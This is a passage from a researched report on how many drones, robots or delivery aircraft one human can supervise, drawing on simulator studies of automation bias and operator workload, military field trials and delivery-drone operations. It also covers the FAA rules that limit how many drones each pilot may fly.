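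Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, attribute this to automation bias, because the operators did not check the computer's next strike against the updated orders. Under management by exception, a wrong strike goes ahead if the operator does nothing. Inattention therefore allows a strike that it would delay under manual control, where someone has to press a button.

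Operators using management by exception correctly called off an attack 13 times. They used the veto button five times and removed the target from the drone's plan eight times, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues saw this as a sign that the operators understood the situation. An auditor who counted only vetoes would have missed most of these interventions.

To a force short of operators, management by exception looks like the best of the four versions. It spares the operator two commands per strike and got the highest total score, even though the researchers deducted points for wrong strikes. A commander who chose by total score would move operators from in the loop to on the loop, and this could happen without anyone deciding that human judgement on strikes mattered less.

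Cummings and Mitchell warned that management by exception might be unacceptable for releasing weapons, despite its better overall performance. They thought it might be more suitable for reconnaissance. Mitchell and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which crews often ran in a similar mode. During the Iraq war it shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

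Other experiments on the same question have had mixed results. In one cited by Cummings and Mitchell, Ruff and colleagues had people supervise up to four simulated drones. The participants did best with management by consent, in which the software proposes an action and waits for approval. A follow-up experiment showed no difference. Of the MIT versions, the active one was closest to management by consent, and it did worst.

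Some of the MIT operators became overloaded in the busy mission. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, sent a second through a defended area and missed six targets. Ignoring some drones worked better, but it is safe only if an ignored drone does nothing. In the manual version, an ignored drone circled and waited for orders, but under management by exception it would attack the next target on its list.

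### Three aircraft or five

NASA tested experienced pilots on a different task, keeping drones clear of other air traffic. For *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues recruited 15 active-duty drone pilots who averaged 1,701 hours on drones. Each pilot flew one, three and five simulated Reapers in separate 40-minute runs. An alert system warned of approaching aircraft and marked the headings and heights to avoid. The pilots also had to send their drones to circle over a series of sites for four or five minutes each, timing each visit with an on-screen stopwatch.

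| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in which the pilot came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Site visits completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Visits per aircraft | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Extra time circling after each visit | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |

Safety barely suffered, though three failures are too few to compare the conditions. Efficiency clearly fell as pilots supervised more aircraft. Five aircraft flying for 40 minutes provide 200 minutes of flight, but they spent about 45 of those minutes circling over sites that the pilot had finished with, at 214 seconds per visit. Three aircraft spent about 12 of their 120 minutes this way.

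The alerts explain much of the difference. Pilots responded to a single conflict about as quickly with five drones as with one. When two drones had conflicts at once, pilots dealt with the one on the main display first and took about 30 seconds to respond to the other, twice as long as usual. Sometimes they did not notice the second conflict until its alarm became more urgent. Pilots also acted late when a visit was over or when a drone could safely return to its course, and no alarm sounded in either case.

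This is a problem for oversight of weapons, because a wrong target sets off an alarm only if the software can detect the error. Even an alarm may not be enough, since people in the MIT experiment let some cancelled strikes go ahead although a sound accompanied every cancellation. NASA's alerts may have worked better because they showed which aircraft was in trouble and where it could safely go.

The NASA pilots said they could comfortably manage about three aircraft without more automation. A study at the Naval Postgraduate School suggests that even two may be too many when things go wrong. McGuire and Monarrez (2021), in *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, observed operators controlling up to four simulated ScanEagles, which are small reconnaissance drones. Five of the six operators broke airspace limits when controlling more than one drone. Some drones collided, and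 operators overlooked or misdiagnosed faults. The operators described tunnel vision when trying to fix one problem while another developed. Their pupils, which widen with mental effort, were larger once they had a second aircraft.

With only six people, the true share who would break the limits could be from about 36% to nearly 100%. The test was also very hard. In one scenario all four engines failed, and in another each drone had a critical or catastrophic emergency, which would rarely happen without a shared cause such as jamming. McGuire and Monarrez concluded that ScanEagle operators were not yet ready to control several aircraft each.

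The number of drones a person can handle depends heavily on the job. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports a series of tests with experienced military operators in a simulated control room. Operators could supervise about 15 aircraft when they only had to check the aircraft's health, such as engine and communications readings. Ten operators then tried to follow a moving vehicle through a city. They kept the cameras locked on it 42% of the time with two linked drones and 31% of the time with one.

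With three drones, the same operators had to guard a building, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Each scenario lasted four minutes, but seven of the ten operators gave up before the end. In a later test with four video feeds, some operators ignored the fourth drone. Most of the pilots in NASA's test completed more work with three aircraft than with one, but they did not have to interpret three videos at once, as operators looking for targets have to do.

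Operators with too many drones may also change how they supervise them. In the test of *FleetScape*, six professional pilots used a three-dimensional display to supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. They stayed aware of the whole fleet with five to ten drones, but with more they mostly reacted to problems as they arose. This is close to management by exception, and the pilots adopted it even though the rules about what the drones could do alone had not changed.

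### Advice on whether to kill

People also accept bad advice from software when they have only one decision to make. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated drone strike. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a humanlike robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times.

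The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification 58% of the time, compared with about 1% when it agreed. In 62% of disagreements, their decision on whether to fire contradicted their first identification. Before hearing the robot, they were right 72% of the time, but after it disagreed their accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than guessing.

Overload cannot explain this result. The images went by quickly, but Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked over each decision and had no other drones to watch. They were more likely to change their minds if they felt unsure or thought the robot was intelligent. They could not look at the target again or consult another source, and giving operators more time might do little good unless they can use it to do one of these things.

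Participants also had some reason to change their minds, because they were unsure of their memory, did not know that the robot was guessing and never learned which answers were correct. They were slower to abandon an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so they did not treat the two possible mistakes as equal. Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make people feel that a grave decision depended on them, not to reproduce military targeting. A trained crew with video of the target and rules for identifying it might resist a bad recommendation more often.

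### Four hours with little to do

Automation can take away so much of an overloaded operator's work that the job becomes boring. Engineers usually automate frequent, predictable tasks first, which leaves the operator with rare and difficult ones. Four drones like those in the fan-out example keep an operator busy two thirds of the time. If software takes over nine in ten tasks, the operator is busy only four minutes an hour but still has to be ready when the software cannot handle a task. Psychologists call this underload, and it can weaken attention much as overload does.

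Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, studied underload in four-hour sessions at MIT. Thirty-nine people aged 19 to 32 took part, three to a room, though software failures spoiled the data for nine. Of the participants, 43% had military experience. Each supervised four largely autonomous vehicles searching for four targets, some hostile. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and the software kept one target hidden until the start of each hour. Participants had to identify targets, approve attacks and, every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, review the software's plan. They could talk, read, eat and use their phones or the internet.

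The required work took up 1.9% of the session, or about four and a half minutes. Video recordings showed that people were distracted for 44% of the time, focused on the task for 34%, and watching the screen while doing something else for 22%. Focus declined over the first three hours and then levelled off.

Participants also created work for themselves by ordering extra searches and asking for new plans, so they were busy for about 11% of the session no matter how often they had to review the plan. This extra activity was associated with faster discovery and destruction of targets, but also with worse tracking, which the software did best when nobody interrupted it. For each additional percentage point of time that an operator was busy, the vehicles tracked their targets for about 0.6 percentage points less of the time.

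Boredom did not ruin everyone's performance. More than a third of participants destroyed both hostile targets in the four hours, and five destroyed neither. In an earlier experiment with busier ten-minute missions, nobody destroyed all five hostile targets, but everyone destroyed at least one. Destroying two targets in four hours is easier than destroying five in ten minutes, so the perfect scores prove little. The complete failures are more worrying, because those participants had plenty of time.

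The best performer was focused for 75% of the session. The second-best spent much of it in a two-hour political argument but looked back at the mission about 42 times an hour. Hart concluded that distracted people can do well if they keep checking. Performance tended to rise with focus, but the relationship was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). People who regularly played video games were worse at destroying targets, perhaps because they were used to more excitement.

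A manager who sees operators reading or chatting may give them more vehicles. That could relieve boredom on an ordinary day but leave nobody with spare attention when several vehicles need help. Practice emergencies would also keep operators busy during quiet periods, and operators could stop practising as soon as a real emergency began. But an organisation short of staff has a strong incentive to add vehicles instead.

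Moving drones between operators may also take longer to help than a supervisor expects. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload. When the number of drones fell slightly between clips, such as from 12 to 10, people tended to rate the work as harder than when the previous clip had also shown 10. After a small increase, they rated it as the same or easier.

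This effect on workload disappeared with larger jumps in the number of drones, but accuracy fell when the number suddenly rose by eight. Taking two drones away from a tired operator might therefore bring less relief than expected from the lower count. The differences were modest, and a seven-second clip doesn't represent a shift well. Hunt and colleagues note that software can do most of this monitoring, and that operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

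### What the simulators leave out

Inexperience probably caused some of the mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues did not consider their participants experts and thought more training could change the results considerably. But inexperience cannot explain all of the mistakes, because the NASA pilots and the military operators in Porat and colleagues' tests had years of practice and still struggled with more than about three aircraft.

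Short sessions are likely to make supervision look easier than it is. In Hart's experiment, attention was still falling in the third hour, long after the MIT and NASA missions would have ended. Predator shifts can last 8 to 12 hours. Hart's participants also did only one session and were competing for a $250 gift card, whereas real crews do this work day after day, often short of sleep.

The lack of real consequences could bias the results either way. People might check a strike more carefully if someone could die. But they might also defer more to a system that their commanders had approved, especially if delay could cost the lives of their own soldiers. Participants who know that researchers are watching may also be more careful than usual.

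Simulator experiments usually include far more errors than a working system would make, because researchers need something to measure. In the MIT missions, headquarters cancelled about five of every 38 targets. If real software chose a wrong target once in a thousand strikes, operators would have much less reason to expect a mistake and hardly any practice at stopping one. The experiments may therefore understate automation bias.

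### Tools that leave the decision to a person

Automation helped most when it handled the cameras and aircraft and left people to judge what they saw. Porat and colleagues asked six experienced operators to watch a building with two drones and report vehicles entering and leaving. The operators worked in pairs, then alone, then alone with software tools that let them sketch a path for the camera to follow, list points for it to revisit, link one drone to the other, or steer a drone by moving its camera.

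A pair took about ten minutes to get the mission running smoothly. One person took six minutes without the tools and two minutes with them. Everyone missed fewer than 1% of suspicious vehicles, and the single operator made fewer duplicate reports than the pair. The pairs found the mission almost boring, while those working alone found it challenging but manageable. For this task, one person with good tools could replace two without any clear loss of vigilance.

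The result did not extend to larger fleets. In a test with three drones and eight operators, a single operator with the tools missed 3% of the vehicles leaving the building, while a team of three missed 1%. The single operator also missed 0.5% of the suspicious vehicles and the team missed none, but the team took longer to get organised and often reported the same vehicle more than once. With four drones, single operators felt lost and teams of four spent too much time coordinating.

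Merging two jobs without better tools worsened performance. Porat and colleagues also tested a slow ground robot that patrolled a border fence, with one person driving and another looking for hazards. When one person did both jobs, the share of hazards missed rose from 2% to 5%, and the average time to identify a hazard rose from three seconds to nine. Only three people did the combined job, but the differences are at least in the expected direction.

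Better warnings can also help. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared visual warnings with warnings that people could feel. Participants reported better situation awareness with touch warnings, alone or combined with visual ones, and no increase in workload. Supervising aircraft was harder than supervising ground vehicles. Participants rated their own awareness, and people can feel well informed while missing something important.

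The automation that NASA's pilots wanted would not require software to choose a target. They wanted a display that switched automatically to the aircraft in danger and prepared an avoidance manoeuvre for them to approve. About 70% would have let the software avoid a collision by itself when immediate action was needed. They also wanted help with timing and routes, so that a drone would leave a site when its visit was over.

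Helping operators understand a problem can reduce the number of machines they can supervise. In Porat and colleagues' test of health monitoring, five operators first compared each drone's readings with a paper checklist, which took five minutes per drone. Colour-coded warnings cut this to two minutes, and later a single warning icon per drone let each operator supervise 15 to 17. The researchers then added graphs of each reading over time, which cut the time needed to find a fault's cause from an average of 13 minutes to usually under five. But operators could now supervise only about ten drones each, because they spent more of their attention working out what had gone wrong.

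## Field trials of one person supervising many machines

In September 2005 a US Air Force pilot controlled four Predator drones at once over southern Nevada. Testers spent six months on training and safety plans, then started with two aircraft and moved to four on the third day, according to the US Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. A new control station let the pilot attack a target with one Predator while the other three flew nearby on standby. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator, so the four aircraft had a crew of five instead of eight.

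### Multi-aircraft control in Iraq

The system entered service in March 2006, with a first sortie in support of the war in Iraq. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) describes pilots who learned to use it on live missions. By July they were flying up to three aircraft each, and their squadron expected to reach four by January 2007. Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Gates, the squadron's director of operations, said the squadron could now fly more sorties per pilot and per control station. It could have only a limited number of stations, so a shortage of equipment was also a reason to use the system.

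The savings the Air Force forecast in 2009 depended on one-to-many control becoming routine, which did not happen. In May 2009 the service was flying each Predator with its own crew and station, according to SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants”* (2009), and its Chief of Staff, General Schwartz, still wanted pilots to fly several. By 2012 pilots had logged thousands of combat hours flying more than one aircraft at a time. But the 38 combat lines of 2009 come to about 333,000 hours a year, so even 9,000 hours would be less than 3% of one year's flying.

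It is unclear exactly when or why the Air Force stopped using the system. The best clues come from McGrogan and Schneider, who wrote in 2011 that multi-aircraft control still had no formal concept of operations, five years after its first combat sortie. Commanders wanted Predators that could find a target, follow it, strike it and assess the damage. A Predator on standby over a fixed site could do little of that until its pilot turned away from the other aircraft. The staffing simulation that predicted savings of 45% to 67% gave each aircraft on a demanding mission its own pilot, so the savings depended on there being many quiet missions.

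Emergencies were another difficulty. A prototype station had a second pilot's seat so an on-call pilot could take over one or more aircraft. If the Air Force kept that seat filled, four aircraft would need two pilots, and the saving in pilots would fall from 75% to 50%. One on-call pilot could cover several stations, but only if they did not all have emergencies at the same time.

This history is evidence against the claim that a shortage of operators is enough to push humans out of the loop. The Air Force had a control station that worked in combat, and it was short of drone pilots for most of the following decade. It still normally assigned one pilot to each aircraft, and in 2014 its planners wanted to let one pilot control several aircraft only on unarmed missions over fixed targets. The shortage may have encouraged the trials, but it did not change how most crews worked.

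### Three Reapers for half an hour

On 6 December 2023 a special operations crew of one pilot and one sensor operator at Cannon Air Force Base flew three Reapers at once for about 30 minutes. Three Reapers normally need six people. This flight went further than the Predator system, where every aircraft kept its own sensor operator.

The flying was simple. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that ordinary control stations launched and landed the Reapers. In between, the crew took control through a new system, moved the areas where the aircraft were circling, and made a climb and a descent. The crew also did basic sensor work to imitate a typical surveillance mission. The stated objectives did not include following a moving target or carrying out a strike.

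Six days later the same wing launched two small Altius drones from a Reaper in flight. An additional crew member controlled them, so the crew grew along with the number of aircraft.

The flights were part of a five-phase plan for crews to fly several Reapers at first, then a mix of drone types, and later whole formations from remote or temporary sites. Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, who led Air Force Special Operations Command, complained that one Reaper patrol took more than 150 people. Sharing crews between patrols would reduce that number only modestly. If 28 of the 150 are pilots and sensor operators, as in the Guardian's count, using one crew for three patrols would save 56 people out of 450, or about 12%. Staffing was only one of the motives, as Bauernfeind also wanted crews to carry less equipment and to operate against stronger enemies.

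The command planned more demonstrations for the summer of 2024, which would include autonomous behaviours and handing control to troops on the ground. It is not clear whether any crew has since flown three Reapers on an ordinary mission. The Reaper may not stay in service long enough for this to matter. McDonald reports in *USAF moves to accelerate massed modular aircraft development* that the Air Force sped up work on a replacement in 2026 after losing Reapers in the war with Iran.

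### A hundred robots and one commander

The largest trial took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, where the US Army has a mock town for urban combat training. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran it as the last exercise of its OFFSET programme. One team, led by Raytheon BBN, built a swarm of small ground robots and quadcopters, most of which cost between $750 and $3,900. A single "swarm commander" directed them with a virtual-reality headset from a room with no view of the robots.

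Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. The hundred included simulated robots, which the commander saw and controlled in the same way as real ones. On the main days of measurement, the commander had between 81 and 93 real robots. The team had hoped to field 250 but ended up with 183, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), and not all of them were available for every shift.

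The commander could handle so many because software did most of the work:

| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Writing the mission plan | The team, before the mission |
| Starting each phase of the plan | The commander |
| Ordering extra tasks, such as surveying a building | The commander, sometimes on a team leader's instructions |
| Choosing which robots to send | Software, or the commander by hand |
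| Planning routes and avoiding obstacles | The robots |
| Clearing traffic jams | The robots, with the commander's help if they stayed stuck |
| Returning for a new battery and calling a replacement | The robots; people changed the batteries |
| Recognising an enemy, a civilian or a bomb | The robots, by reading printed tags |

Without this automation, arranging landings for battery changes would have taken all of one person's time. The quadcopters could fly for 10 to 20 minutes. If 81 of them flew continuously for 20 minutes each, one would have to land about every 15 seconds.

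In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compared the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play from a prepared list and adjusts it. The commander selected a building and a task, and software could work out which robots had the right cameras and were close enough.

One person supervised a hundred robots at the controls, but many other people helped run the operation. Safety spotters watched the robots, technicians prepared them, and someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived aircraft the mock enemy had put out of action. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles on the programme's other team: a commander who set objectives, an operator who gave the swarm its orders, an engineer who monitored the robots' health, a field operations officer, and field support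 staff.

### How often the commander was overloaded

Adams and colleagues recorded workload in 12 shifts. The commander wore a microphone and a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate mental, physical, hearing and speech workload. The researchers added a value for visual workload and converted the total to a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload. McGrogan and Schneider's threshold for Predator pilots was also 60, but on a different scale.

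Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about half an hour in 17 hours. None were in the underload range, and the average estimate was 46.6. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

The number of robots does not explain when overload occurred:

| Shift | Robots available | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 p.m. | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
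| 14 November | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 91 real, later also 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, noon | Up to 125 simulated, then 81 real and 30 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 1.30 p.m., two commanders | 140 real and 50 simulated | 0% for the one measured |

Overload was highest with the fewest robots. On 16 November important visitors were watching, and the team wanted to keep as many robots moving as possible. The commander normally waited for robots to clear their own traffic jams, but that day stepped in early and issued many new orders. Overload reached 16% during the visit and fell to 5% afterwards.

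The longest spell came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to give orders to just 30 simulated robots. The wind was also stronger than the team had ever flown in, which is probably why some of the older quadcopters crashed later in the shift. The commander could not call the rest back until the display was receiving their positions again.

Both commanders said that choosing individual robots by hand was hard work. One felt "red lined" when the automatic choice could not be trusted. The software sometimes mixed real and simulated aircraft, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The same commander said "We were flying blind" about giving orders when the displayed positions were at least half a minute out of date.

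In the fan-out model, these problems both lengthen interaction time and shorten neglect time. A swarm that one person can easily supervise in good conditions may need several people after a network failure, when every robot may need help at once.

### How far to trust the 3%

The estimate has a serious gap as evidence about oversight because Adams and colleagues never measured visual workload. The commander's job depended heavily on looking, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so they used an average value from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. That value could not rise when the display became crowded, so the method could miss overload at those moments. They did the same for speech in several shifts, including the final one with no overload. The noise meter also kept failing, and they replaced its bad readings with random values around the average.

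Other errors probably pushed the figure up. Stress raises the heart rate, and the software sometimes counted this as hard physical work when a commander was hardly moving. At 10.43 on 16 November, it estimated physical workload at 63, while the commander's own rating was 34. The commanders' ratings of their overall workload averaged 33 and were generally lower than the software's estimates.

There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. They had been on the project for four years and spent three to eight hours a week using the interface. A soldier who had taken only a short course would probably do worse. But the commanders worked in a cold building during exhausting two-week exercises, with equipment that often broke. A finished product should be easier to use.

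Adams told Oregon State University that the commanders had never felt unable to continue, and called the study a first step, not "a final solution". That seems fair. The trial is good evidence that a trained person can keep a large, highly automated swarm working for up to three and a half hours, but it did not measure how often the commander made wrong decisions, which can happen even when workload is low.

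### Drones that fly with fighters

Fighter pilots have less attention to spare than a swarm commander because they also fly their own aircraft. The US Air Force plans to give them Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. It has ordered two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury, and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032.

The number of drones per pilot is unsettled. Trevithick notes that past proposals have ranged from three to eight. If all 500 drones flew at once, they would need 167 pilots at three drones each, or 63 at eight. The drone in the earlier fan-out example needed a sixth of its operator's time. A pilot who spent half the time on their own jet would have 20% left before reaching the 70% limit, enough for one such drone but not two. With eight drones, the same limit would allow 2.5% of the pilot's time for each,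 or 90 seconds an hour.

Flight tests still pair one pilot with one drone. In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot took control of a Fury drone in flight (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot acted as a "quarterback" and gave the drone high-level orders (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). This shows that the link and the controls work, but we can learn little from one drone about the workload of supervising three or eight. That autumn the Air Force was preparing a larger test, an exercise called Emerald Flag in which the drones would join crewed aircraft (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*).

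On 1 December 2026 General Cropsey, who thinks today's operators are already overloaded, said of the future connected force, "I think we risk drowning people in the data." Cropsey was worried about the person who must decide "where to point, what to shoot", and wanted that decision to be as intuitive as using a phone. A simple screen would reduce the pilot's work by leaving things out. If software selects what to leave out, it also influences which targets the pilot considers and how certain those targets look.

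Cropsey wanted this technology so that pilots could make "faster, better, more lethal decisions". The main motive was speed, and Cropsey did not cite a shortage of pilots.

### Moving machines and judging targets

These trials seem to show that one person can supervise the movement of many more machines than they can judge targets for. The Predator pilot controlled four aircraft but attacked with one, and four other people watched the cameras. The Reaper crew practised circling and changing height. At Fort Campbell, "hostiles" were printed tags that a robot's camera could read like a barcode. A table listed what each tag stood for, so nobody had to decide whether a man carrying a long object was a fighter or a farmer.

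None of the field trials tested how many targets a person can judge before making mistakes. The evidence for a low limit comes from simulators, where experienced operators struggled to follow three video feeds.

Movement was not always easy to supervise either. At Fort Campbell, much of the commander's work came from traffic jams, wind, lost signals and the awkward job of steering a ground robot to within about two feet of an object. How well supervision of movement scales depends on whether the automation can handle such problems without help.

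The number of targets also matters more than the number of machines. If 90 robots find three possible enemies in an hour, the commander has plenty of time to examine each one. If a proper check takes two minutes and the commander spends 70% of the hour on checks, he or she can make 21, so each robot could report a possible target only about once every four hours. Robots searching a town full of people would probably report far more often. Adams and colleagues expected recognition errors, or even a few live video feeds, to add to the commander's workload.

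Video would not always be available. In earlier exercises, the team had found the images poor and the radio capacity too limited. Robots inside buildings lost contact altogether, so no one outside could have checked what they detected, however many operators the team had.

It can also be hard to tell an order to move from an order to use force. Some of the robots carried a simulated anti-personnel payload, and reading a tag could trigger a response automatically. If a robot was searching a building out of contact, the order to go in might be the last human decision before it acted. With real weapons, a commander could authorise an attack while believing they were only directing the robots' movements.

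Predator crews in 2006 could avoid this by having one pilot fly several aircraft while a separate sensor operator watched each camera. A person still watches every target under this arrangement, but it reduces only the number of pilots needed, and by 2019 the Air Force was even shorter of sensor operators than of pilots.

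## Delivery drones and driverless cars

Companies that run delivery drones and driverless taxis need people to supervise movement but never to choose a target. Field trials found that one person can supervise the movement of many machines, and companies assign far more machines to each person than air forces do. A pilot at one Texas delivery firm watches up to ten drones, and the driverless-taxi company Waymo has about 43 cars for each remote assistant on duty. A company may want fewer supervisors even when it can hire as many as it likes, so these fleets help test the claim that shortages push humans out of the loop.

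### What supervision costs

As an illustration with invented prices, suppose an hour of a supervisor's time costs $40, including training and equipment, and each drone makes two deliveries an hour.

| Drones per supervisor | Supervision cost per delivery |
|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 |
| 3 | $6.67 |
| 10 | $2.00 |
| 50 | $0.40 |

If customers pay $6 per delivery, a company with three drones per supervisor loses money even if the drones cost nothing to run. With ten, it has $4 per delivery left for other costs and profit. Going from one drone per supervisor to ten saves $18 per delivery, while going from ten to fifty saves only another $1.60. The company therefore has a much stronger reason to give up one-to-one supervision than to push its staff to their limit, although saving $1.60 per delivery adds up to $1.6 million over a million deliveries.

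A company can end up with more machines per person because it cannot fill its posts at the wage it offers, or because it removes posts to cut costs even though it has plenty of applicants. Higher pay should ease a shortage, but it strengthens the motive to cut costs. If the supervisor in the example cost $60 an hour, going from one drone to ten would save $27 per delivery instead of $18.

Companies that run these fleets seem to take humans out of the loop mainly to cut costs. Training a delivery drone pilot takes weeks, compared with roughly a year for a Reaper crew, and Waymo employs half of its remote assistants overseas. A company that can train operators this quickly or hire them abroad is unlikely to have a shortage that lasts as long as the Air Force's.

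### Watching ten drones

Trevor Wischnewsky is a remote pilot for Flytrex, which delivers food and other goods by drone around Dallas. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review profile of Wischnewsky that compares the job to an air traffic controller's. Wischnewsky monitors the drones from an operations centre, with up to ten in the air at the busiest times, and normally does not fly them.

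The pilot's job is to step in when something goes wrong, most often because of the weather. Wischnewsky recalled bringing a drone back when the wind picked up seconds after take-off. Flytrex requires its pilots to hold a drone certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American civil aviation regulator, and to complete the company's own FAA-approved course. Other companies also fly over Dallas, and their drones automatically share their positions to avoid collisions, so a pilot does not have to keep every pair apart.

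### Seventy-six drones and little to do

Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, let researchers test its pilots with far more aircraft. The researchers included Julie Adams, who had earlier studied the swarm commanders at Fort Campbell. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, which used Wing's own simulator and control screens. Seven pilots took part, but the researchers excluded one because of a wrong simulator setting.

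Each pilot worked two one-hour sessions on the same day, supervising deliveries over a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas. The first session had about 30 drones in flight, from either 10 or 24 launch sites. The second always had 24 sites and many more drones. In both sessions, a crewed aircraft approached in the second ten-minute block, two approached in the fourth, and the weather turned bad in the last block.

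The researchers estimated workload with body sensors and a noise meter, as at Fort Campbell. They also used an eye tracker, which the headset at Fort Campbell had made impossible. They counted workload scores of 60 or more out of 100 as overload and scores below 20 as underload. To test situation awareness, they asked pilots 18 questions per session about what was happening and what would happen next.

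| | 10 sites, fewer drones | 24 sites, fewer drones | 24 sites, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average drones in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload estimated by sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload rated by pilots | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

More than doubling the number of drones made no measurable difference to average workload. Adams and colleagues also ran a computer model of the job, set to the average number of drones that had been in flight in each kind of session. It predicted overload in all of them, with average scores of 78 for fewer drones and 92 for more. The model treated the workload of watching *n* drones as

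*w* = *a*(1 + 0.5 ln *n*)

where *a* is the workload of watching one. Under this formula, going from 27 drones to 76 adds about 20%, because people can scan a crowded screen efficiently. If every drone added the same amount of work, the workload would nearly triple.

Workload probably stayed flat because the pilots had almost nothing to do for any single drone. Software assigned the orders and flew the deliveries. A Wing pilot can pause the system, which stops more drones from leaving, or order drones to land, but the test did not include landing orders. Pausing 76 drones is as easy as pausing 27, so fan-out, which assumes that each machine needs its own share of attention, does not describe this job well. Pilots spent about 71% of their screen time on the map of crewed aircraft and 24% on Wing's own display.

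Adams and colleagues wrote that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. That claim is too strong for a test of six people in which no drone broke down. The researchers chose conditions they expected to make little difference, and planned to vary harder ones, such as the size of the area, in a second phase. Every pilot also handled the larger fleet in the second session, so the hour of practice beforehand could have hidden some of the extra effort.

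The awareness questions were easy, too. The right answer to most of the yes-or-no questions was "no", and when pilots were asked to name the most erratic aircraft, the researchers accepted any aircraft on the map if no crewed aircraft was approaching. A pilot who noticed nothing would have got at least 14 of the 18 questions right (78%) by always answering "no" and naming an aircraft at random.

The weather change was a better test, because pilots had to notice a new line of text and pause deliveries. In the session with fewer drones, four of the six apparently had not reacted after about two minutes, and three still had not after nearly six. Only one was that slow with the larger fleet. The researchers had not told the first two pilots when to expect a weather update, which may explain some of the delays. Overload cannot have caused them, because workload never came near 60. The pilots'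 own ratings averaged below 20 in the busier session, which suggests that boredom is a bigger risk in this job than overwork.

### US limits on drones per pilot

In early December 2026, US rules still limited each small-drone pilot to one aircraft at a time unless the FAA granted a waiver, according to the FAA's *ASHub Waiver Instructions*. The number a pilot may fly under a waiver depends on the aircraft and the location.

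| Rule or permission | Drones per pilot | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small-drone rule | 1 | The FAA can waive the limit |
| Hylio, 2024 | Up to 3 | Farm drones weighing over 55 pounds |
| Wing, May to August 2025 | Up to 50 | Only in areas closed to the public |
| Proposed Part 108 | No fixed number | The FAA would judge each proposal |

Hylio, a Texas company, asked to fly its crop-spraying drones without a separate observer, according to the FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2024). Wing's permission for 50 drones did not cover deliveries to ordinary homes. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) limited the flights to areas that only participants could enter, normally below 200 feet. The drones had to follow planned routes inside an electronic boundary, and each needed an independent system to bring it down safely if the control link failed. The FAA therefore allowed more drones per pilot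 where the software could contain a failure and few people could be hurt.

Part 108 is a proposed set of rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Each certified company would have an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who would watch the aircraft and intervene if necessary. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says neither would need a pilot's certificate. Companies would take over responsibility for training, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS* says a company with the simpler of two kinds of authorisation could have up to 100 delivery drones, but this limit applies to its whole fleet, not to the number of drones per coordinator.

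In a passage quoted by DroneXL (2025), the FAA justified dropping the certificate by arguing that greater autonomy is changing the pilot's role. It did not cite a shortage of pilots there. Even so, dropping the certificate would make supervisors easier to find and probably cheaper to hire, while each might be responsible for more aircraft.

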